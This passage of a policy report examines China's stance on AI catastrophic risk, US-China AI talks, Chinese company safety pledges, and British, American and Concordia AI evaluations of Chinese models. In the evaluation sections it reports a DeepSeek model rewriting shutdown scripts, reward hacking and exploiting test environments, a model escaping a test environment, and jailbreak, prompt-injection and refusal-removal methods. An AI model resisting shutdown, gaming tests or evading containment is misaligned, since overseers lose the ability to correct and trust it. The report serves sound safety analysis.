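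Official writers also used the intrusion to promote Chinese technology. In their account, rigid safety rules prevented American closed models from helping Hugging Face, and an open model from Zhipu resolved the crisis. These writers can thus take loss of control seriously and still conclude that the world needs more Chinese AI.

Chen's list helps explain why Beijing can issue warnings and reject a slowdown in the same week. If the main danger is that enemies have stronger AI, a Chinese slowdown would make China less safe. By the same logic, Beijing should welcome an American slowdown, since it would delay the next Mythos. Guo's reply shows no sign of this reasoning. He may have assumed that American companies would not slow down, or he may not have wanted to endorse an essay that called for more chip controls.

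### Reasons to refuse

Beijing could have believed everything Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI and still refused his terms, because if both countries slowed down while the United States went on restricting chips, the American lead would last. In its policy paper earlier in the year, Anthropic had openly argued for preserving that lead, saying that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing had an obvious question about cooperating on safety while losing access to computing power: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

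Washington did not want a slowdown either. On 13 September President Trump played down calls for his administration to intervene, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. The *Global Times* had called Anthropic's plan an attempt to contain China. Both fears are reasonable, because the effect depends on which part of the plan governments carry out. China would catch up if only American companies slowed down, but would stay behind if everyone slowed down under the existing chip controls.

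Guo's reply doesn't prove that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk, any more than Trump's proves that Washington is. The American record is mixed too. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's. A government can therefore reject a general slowdown and still act against particular models.

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, offers another explanation for Beijing's position: Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. On this view, they accept that AI could escape control but expect rules and technical safeguards to prevent it. This explanation fits the official texts better than indifference or alarm would, and it also fits the more hesitant opinions that Sheehan and Zhuang found outside state media.

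The refusal is thus weak evidence about what Chinese leaders believe, though the lack of a public counter-offer is somewhat better evidence. Leaders who feared loss of control above all could have proposed that both countries slow down, with inspections, if Washington lifted its chip controls. Washington would probably have said no, but Beijing would have lost little by asking. Chinese negotiators may have raised the idea in private, but nothing like it appears in the published results of the summit two weeks later.

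### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

China and the United States began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A ChinaFile contributor says that round made no meaningful progress, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

The two countries did reach one agreement in the meantime. When Xi met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, both leaders stated that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that leaders of both countries have accepted. Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing it, while the ChinaFile contributor treats Geneva as a failure and Lima as separate proof that the two countries can agree on narrow subjects.

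The limit is narrow. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines for those systems and to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. Until they agree, either government could use AI to detect an attack or advise a commander, and a person who relies on bad advice from a machine has only nominal control.

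Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted the talks. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", ranked the dialogue among the visit's three most important achievements. ChinaFile's editors think Mythos frightened American officials into talking.

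The Chinese side hinted at a broader agenda. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and compete to be safer. Around the time of Trump's visit, Sun suggested joint work on AI agents that escape control, and Cai included loss of control in her list of subjects for talks.

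This reverses the pattern that Geopolitechs reported from unofficial meetings, where mainly the Americans raised such risks. The change may be real, since Mythos had alarmed people in both countries. But Sun and Cai are academics who specialise in relations with the United States, whereas the Chinese participants in those meetings included policymakers and people from industry. Nobody who spoke for the Chinese government in May named loss of control as a subject for the talks.

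### The first dialogue and the Washington summit

Bessent had predicted that talks would start within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they started about four months after it. On 21 September the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two countries' trade teams had discussed AI. Three days later a commerce ministry spokesman confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

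Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators also discussed tariff reductions, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade deal in that round, the eighth of its kind. The spokesman gave AI one sentence and did not mention any risk.

Discussing AI through the trade channel gives it a powerful official's attention but makes progress dependent on the trade relationship. Foreign ministry officials led the Chinese side in Geneva. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, has far more authority than they did, though no obvious expertise in AI safety. Because the negotiators are already discussing tariffs and export controls, Beijing could offer cooperation on safety in exchange for chips, or withhold it when Washington imposes new restrictions.

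Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Just after the leaders' meetings ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the visit. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported two points of consensus. The governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters account with the same terms.

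Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement, however, used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The new name is therefore poor evidence that Xi has accepted the idea of machines far more capable than humans.

### The November round

As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the November round took place, and neither government has announced a result. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, cited Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched a dialogue. This does not necessarily mean that officials had met again, since the two governments had already announced the dialogue in September. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert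 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as upcoming. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

Bessent expected the November talks to address the safety of advanced AI, a broader subject than the non-state actors he had emphasised in May. He also wanted the incident channel to let either government promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

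The channel's usefulness depends on the missing details. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had suggested such a channel in May because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into American power companies, a quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But the laboratory would first have to tell the government, the government would have to judge the incident serious enough to warrant a message, and someone in Washington would have to believe it. TC260's voluntary guide to grading AI incidents could help the government judge how serious an incident is, but whether the laboratory tells the government depends on reporting rules for companies.

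### What each step cost Beijing

Most of these steps committed China to very little:

| Step | What China accepted | Cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | One exchange of views | Almost none |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear weapons | Small |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A dialogue with no published agenda | Almost none |
| Reply to the slowdown call, September 2026 | Nothing | None |
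| First dialogue under the trade mechanism, September 2026 | Discussion of AI alongside tariffs | Almost none, with some gain in bargaining power |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Another round of talks and an incident channel | Little so far; potentially substantial once the channel operates |

The nuclear statement would be embarrassing to break and rules out a military option, at least on paper. But Chinese leaders have little reason to want that option, because a Party that insists on controlling the army is very unlikely to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The statement is good evidence that both governments can agree on a limit that suits them, but weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit that goes against its interests.

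Beijing made a modest political concession by resuming the dialogue while American chip controls remained in force. Critics cited by ChinaFile would not consider this a concession, because they expect Chinese officials to use the meetings to complain about those controls. The published accounts of the 2026 talks give too little detail to show whether officials did so.

The incident channel could be the first of these steps to have a serious downside for Beijing. To warn Washington about a dangerous Chinese model, Beijing would have to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of it. The warning might also reveal how capable the model was and expose the company to American sanctions. However, the best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models, so at first China would probably learn more through the channel than it disclosed. Beijing would face a harder decision when a Chinese laboratory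 first had a serious accident that foreigners had not yet noticed.

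## What Chinese AI developers do about extreme risks

The Chinese government could warn the US government about a dangerous Chinese model only if the company that built it noticed the danger and reported it. Chinese rules require almost no testing for extreme risks, so most of what developers do about these risks is voluntary. Chinese companies have signed two sets of safety pledges, outsiders have tested several of their strongest models, and in 2026 a few companies changed how they release or restrict those models.

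### The Seoul and CAICT pledges

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent did not sign.

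More Chinese companies signed the domestic AI Safety Commitments, which the industry alliance that works with CAICT launched on 24 December 2024. Concordia AI names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and all three Seoul signatories among the 17 firms. They agreed to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test their models, for instance by red-teaming
- protect data
- secure their software and hardware
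- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- do research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

None of these pledges sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. A company could keep all six and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons, as long as it had a safety team and had run some tests.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories for details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and referred them to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2025 it issued a revised version of the pledges. In the sixth, CAICT now asks companies to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess misuse in high-risk settings, but Concordia AI notes that the text does not define the frontier risks. A seventh pledge covers international exchange.

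Five more firms joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is a leading developer of frontier models. Concordia AI names only some of the 22 signatories, and ByteDance and Moonshot are not among those it names.

### Promised documents and test results

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

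They also report that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of the domestic commitments. A reader disputed this below the article, writing that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the first. The reader may be right about the signatures, since Concordia AI counts the five new firms as additions to the original 17. But the disclosures reveal little, because CAICT's website summarises 43 common practices in general terms, without details of what individual companies do.

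Published test results are also rare. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31, as reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had a result available by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

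The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The 857 models probably include many small or minor ones that nobody would test for extreme risks, and companies may have tested others privately. The figure of nine is still a problem, because outsiders cannot use results published after a launch to judge beforehand whether it is safe. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its results do not show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

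### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The most developed Chinese document of the kind promised in Seoul comes from a state-backed research institute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework in July 2025. It covers seven areas of risk:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that AI carries out without human control
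- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each area has a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, and a "red line", which marks an intolerable level of risk. The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy it normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control its deployment |
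| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The instruction to suspend work is what the domestic pledges lack. It is also close to what companies promised in Seoul.

The laboratory tested 18 leading models against these lines in 2025, and none crossed a red line. No model reached the yellow zone for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. These results are now old, especially for cyber offence, where models have improved quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's February 2026 update, adds ways to reduce the risks.

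Elmgren and colleagues consider the 2025 tests a significant advance because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluators were studying much the same risks as British and American evaluators, with similar methods. Elmgren and colleagues still regard Chinese work in this field as much less mature.

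### Company ratings and Concordia AI's monitor

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades Chinese and Western companies on the same scale. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) placed Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, along with the American companies xAI and Meta, well behind the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The five lower-ranked companies had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and governance, including their whistleblowing policies.

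For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, nor did xAI or the French company Mistral. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The institute found no company's measures adequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control.

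The institute has long campaigned for tough action on catastrophic risk, so its standards may be stricter than other people's. The grades also depend largely on public documents, which makes them better evidence of a company's openness than of its models' safety. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will get low grades.

Concordia AI tests the models themselves. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with models from 15 developers worldwide, and its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform monitors cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI runs the same benchmarks on each model and combines the scores for dangerous abilities and for safety into a risk index. A more capable model therefore gets a higher risk score unless its safety also improves. In the first report, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models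 had consistently low risk scores, while scores for the Chinese model families varied, according to Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its platform in July, so changes in method may explain part of the rise.

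The difference between misuse and loss of control probably reflects companies' incentives. A chatbot that gives instructions for a weapon can cause a scandal the same day, and the CAC's content rules have also given companies practice in training models to refuse. Few customers or regulators ask whether a model would resist being turned off. However, the platform covers developers in several countries, so the May finding is not specific to Chinese companies.

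### British and American government tests

Three government reports from the summer of 2026 concern the hacking abilities of the best Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Zhipu had published no results of its own on hacking, safeguards or the security of agents.

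GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biological answers were correct.

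In another test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries to see whether an attacker could take over an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted new attacks better than other open-weight models, but less well than the American models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but tested the American models' safeguards as ordinary customers encounter them, including any extra filters around the model. This fairly compares what a criminal could get from each, because anyone can run GLM-5.2 as CAISI did. It could understate Zhipu's efforts, though, because Zhipu's own online service may have filters that CAISI did not test.

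CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result would probably not carry over to a well-protected bank.

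Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full abilities, so this assessment does not compare the safeguards of the two countries' models. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3 also got past a test environment at the British institute.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. One run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

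These tests covered misuse, in which the model does what an attacker asks. A model that scores well on them is not necessarily more likely to defy its user, but an AI system that escaped control could use the same skills.

### The test DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek went further than the domestic pledges require when it paid Concordia AI to test a version of its main model for extreme risks and publish the results. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* appeared on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI still has some interest in good relations with developers, because they might hire it again, but several of its findings are unflattering to DeepSeek.

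The testers used the model through an online interface, without access to its inner workings. They tested it with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can put around a model. They compared it with DeepSeek's version from April, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The main findings were:

| Area | Finding for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
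| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Easier to catch manipulating than the April version; refuses harmful persuasion more often, but still clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods |

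Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. TC260's framework had described the same behaviour two months earlier.

Concordia AI advises caution about this figure because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or treat the shutdown as part of a game, so 40 percent is a poor estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The result does show that the model will sometimes interfere with its off switch. Because DeepSeek's model is open-weight, the lower figure applies only where the company running it has added guardrails.

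When the testers adapted their jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) to a model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain on biological risks.

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas. Concordia AI points out that this does not necessarily make it safer to release, because a less capable model with weak protection can still do harm. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

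State-affiliated testers have sometimes looked for different problems in DeepSeek's models. When CAICT examined the earlier R1 model with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk", ChinAI reports. DeepSeek had no obvious need to commission a shutdown-resistance test for the Chinese market, so its decision to do so suggests some interest in the subject, though it may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers. The results of the shutdown test came out more than three months after the date in the tested model's name, too late to inform its release.

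### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company had planned. It promised to publish them two weeks after the launch, following a safety evaluation and work to harden the model against misuse, according to IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026). It released the weights on 28 August.

Zhipu was fairly open about the reason. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, quotes a section of the model's documentation headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", in which Zhipu says that these abilities developed faster than expected. The biggest gains were "further up the exploitation chain", or closer to a finished attack. One of the tests Zhipu used was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The scores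 below come from Zhipu and from the government testers:

| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | Zhipu |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | CAISI |

Zhipu's own score for GLM-5.2 is close to what the government testers found, so its score for GLM-5.3 is probably roughly accurate too. If so, an open Chinese model came close on this test to the version of Mythos that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. This is only one benchmark, and Cornelißen notes that GLM-5.3 was still behind the newest American models at exploiting flaws, though slightly ahead at finding them.

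The delay resembles what the scientists in London requested in April for open models that are good at hacking. It put Zhipu at a competitive disadvantage, since Chinese companies were releasing new models almost weekly and Zhipu was competing with Moonshot for first place among open models. But Zhipu announced the release schedule before it had finished the evaluation. It seems to have used the two weeks to fix problems, with little doubt that it would publish the weights afterward.

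Zhipu also worked with Tsinghua University, Qi An-Xin, a Tencent security lab and other teams to look for flaws in real software. According to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. This gives defenders a chance to fix the flaws before attackers find them with the same model, but it does not test whether the model is safe to publish.

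GLM-5.3's licence offers little extra protection. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that it requires a security review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service. A small hosting company needs no review, and a criminal with a downloaded copy can ignore the licence. The rule would mainly affect large cloud providers, which are also most likely to take business from Zhipu.

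### Changes at Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Concordia AI reports that Moonshot had added limits on cyber offence to Kimi by late October. Three months earlier, the British and American testers had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop offensive work, so outside criticism may have influenced Moonshot. If the limits apply only to Moonshot's own service, they will not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

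ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI developers, had a new safety department by mid-October. The domestic pledges call for teams like this. The department's importance will depend on whether it can delay a product the rest of the company wants to launch.

DeepSeek has worked on "reward hacking", in which an AI agent trained to get high scores learns to get them without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the test. This is a problem for anyone selling a coding agent, so DeepSeek had commercial reasons to deal with it. It is also relevant to loss of control, since some models in TC260's examples broke out of their test environments to improve their scores. Concordia AI still found in its November assessment that DeepSeek's model sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

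### Why open weights matter

All three companies whose models the governments tested publish the weights of their strongest models. According to UK AISI, a developer that does this permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, or withdraw the model, because people can copy the model and run it on private computers.

Someone with a model's weights can also often undo its refusal training, and CAISI mentions "abliteration" as one technique for doing so. CAISI tried to misuse GLM-5.2 only by writing prompts, so it treats its results as a minimum estimate of the potential for misuse. Improvements in misuse safeguards, such as those Concordia AI reported in May, are therefore less effective for open models than for closed ones.

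A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model after releasing its weights can only make its next model safer. Testing before release therefore matters much more for Chinese developers than for a company that keeps its weights private, but SemiAnalysis found almost no published results from such testing.

When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, the gap between open and closed models gives defenders such as banks and power companies some time to repair their systems before criminals can download a model with the same ability and no safeguards. UK AISI estimated that this time had shrunk to between four and seven months by the summer of 2026.

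### The Chinese case for openness

Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders because security teams can inspect, modify and run them on their own computers, without sending sensitive data to another company. The developers can point to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion. UK AISI accepts much of this argument. It adds that the provider cannot change or withdraw an open model that a user depends on, and that some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

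Chinese developers also have commercial and political reasons to release their models openly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investors and talent. Chip shortages make it hard for them to serve many customers while training the next model, so letting others run the current one saves computing power. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. The Jamestown Foundation also describes openness as a response to China's lack of computing power.

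Companies do not all benefit equally from open models. Technicians at Moonshot told a visitor in May that their research team favoured open models, while the marketing team preferred closed ones because they bring in more revenue, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thinks it did so for business reasons. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models, and it now seeks a share of the revenue when others sell access to them. Safety appears to have had little to do with either decision.

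Webster also considers why Beijing permits these releases, which it could easily stop. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with AI models, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. Foreign governments could already break into Chinese systems before these models existed, so an open model may not add much to that threat. A dangerous attack also takes skilled people and computing power. Several Chinese experts told him that American companies would probably run into any extraordinary danger first. Webster cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind, and suggests that officials may therefore expect to have time to block a dangerous release.

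The last argument has two weaknesses. American companies often discover dangers in models they have not released, and China may hear about them late or in little detail, as it did with Mythos. The warning time also shrinks as Chinese developers catch up. Webster asked in mid-August whether officials would accept the open release of a model as capable as Mythos. Eleven days later, nobody stopped Zhipu from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

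Beijing may soon stop leaving release decisions to companies. The Jamestown Foundation expects a tiered system in which companies could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. A review would protect people only if the reviewers could block a release and finished before the weights went online.

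## How well the statements predict practice

Chinese warnings about AI range from a clause in a speech by Xi to a professor's prediction of human extinction, and people often quote them together as if they were the same kind of evidence. The table sorts the main warnings by their answers to four questions, which determine how much weight each one deserves.

| Statement | Risk named | Speaker's authority | Audience | Commitment |
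|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, 2018 | "Potential risks" | Highest | Officials | None |
| Gao Wen and colleagues, 2021 | Catastrophe, loss of control | Advisory | Chinese scientists | None |
| Zeng Yi at the UN, July 2023 | Extinction | None over policy | Governments | None |
| Zhang Jun at the UN, July 2023 | Risks beyond human control | Ambassador | Governments | None |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Human control, in one phrase | Highest | Mostly developing countries | Nothing anyone can check |
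| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, problems of control | Vice minister | Governments | No new requirements |
| Scientists' Beijing statement, March 2024 | Catastrophe, loss of control | Scientists, one leading company head | Governments, developers | No deadline or penalty |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | AI safety, among public hazards | Highest | Officials | An oversight system, with no details |
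| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | AI control of nuclear weapons | Highest | The world | Human control over nuclear weapons |
| Company pledges, December 2024 | Frontier safety, undefined | Over their own models | CAICT, the public | Safety teams and tests, no stopping point |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | Reckless competition | Standing Committee | Foreign elites | Not to compete recklessly |
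| Politburo session, April 2025 | "Unprecedented" risks | Highest | Officials | Warning and emergency systems |
| Xi to the Politburo, January 2026 | Technology out of control | Highest | Officials | Warning and emergency systems |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Loss of control | Highest | China and the world | Training and aid, no limits on models |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Subversion, cyberattack, espionage | Minister | Officials | Proposals for laws and monitoring |
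| TC260's third framework, September 2026 | Catastrophe, loss of control | Regulator's experts | Developers | Voluntary advice |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | Party journal | Party readers | None |

Ten of the 17 statements mention catastrophe, extinction or technology beyond human control. Five others are general. The remaining two, the nuclear statement and Chen's essay, concern specific dangers, but not an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

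The ten statements rarely combine a clear warning with a firm commitment, and none of them obliges a Chinese company or ministry to do anything. The firmest promise, on nuclear weapons, covers a single military use. The plainest warnings come from scientists who can't make rules, while the people with the most power have usually spoken in general terms.

The *Qiushi* essay is a partial exception. Published on 16 November 2026 in the Party's leading journal, it warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view.

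The essay's proposals are much milder than its diagnosis. An excerpt on *Qiushi*'s website recommends drawing safety "red lines", but doesn't specify any, and recommends leaving industry room to experiment. It suggests that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

### How a list of quotations can mislead

A collection of accurate quotations can still overstate the case. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps a list of "promising signals" from China, which it presents as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The version of 13 October 2026 has 13 entries:

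| Subject of the quoted words | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, extinction or loss of control | Xi in Shanghai; TC260; Zhang Jun; CnAISDA and Andrew Yao; Zeng at the UN; Zeng's open letters and interview; the panel with Bernie Sanders; Xiao Qian | 8 |
| Governance or competition in general | Ding; Li Qiang; the Global AI Governance Initiative; the Bletchley Declaration | 4 |
| One military use | Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons | 1 |

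Five of the eight entries in the first row come from scholars, and Zeng is the main speaker in three of those five. The row's other three entries are a speech, a diplomat's remarks and a voluntary framework. The table's 13 entries therefore provide far fewer than 13 independent pieces of evidence. Only the nuclear entry records a limit that China accepted.

MIRI's editing also makes Xi's speech sound more single-minded than it was. The entry joins phrases from three separate passages, and its ellipsis removes Xi's call for "precise and effective" oversight. The entry ends with "under human control", but in Xi's full text the next sentence objects to countries overstretching national security. The phrase about a "consensus-based" framework comes from a passage on the United Nations and technical standards.

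Earlier versions made stronger claims. In April, MIRI included *The Economist*'s judgement that Xi took "the doomers' concerns seriously", which is a British magazine's interpretation rather than a Chinese statement. In July, MIRI introduced Xi's words as a warning that AI "could escape human control", though he had spoken only of measures to prevent loss of control. MIRI had removed both passages by October.

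MIRI makes two of its other entries look weaker than they are. It quotes general language from the Bletchley Declaration but not the warning of "catastrophic" harm, and it leaves out the Initiative's line on human control. These omissions suggest haste more than a wish to mislead.

The bigger problem is that the list includes only promising signals. It leaves out Chen's essay and the foreign ministry's reply about "fear-mongering", though both appeared a month before the October update. Readers can't tell how typical the 13 quotations are without seeing the opposing statements too. A list of only Chinese dismissals would have the same problem.

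### Three explanations

At least three motives could produce these statements. Leaders may really fear that AI systems will escape everyone's control. They may fear for the Party's control over society and use the same words. Or they may be positioning China for standing and advantage abroad, where talk of safety helps to win a place in negotiations and customers for Chinese technology. Each motive predicts different conduct:

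| Conduct | Fear of AI escaping control | Fear for political control | Positioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Research on control; a testing institute with staff | Censorship and monitoring | Conferences, training, headquarters |
| Binding rules | Tests for deception and self-replication | Content rules, registration, labels | Few new duties at home |
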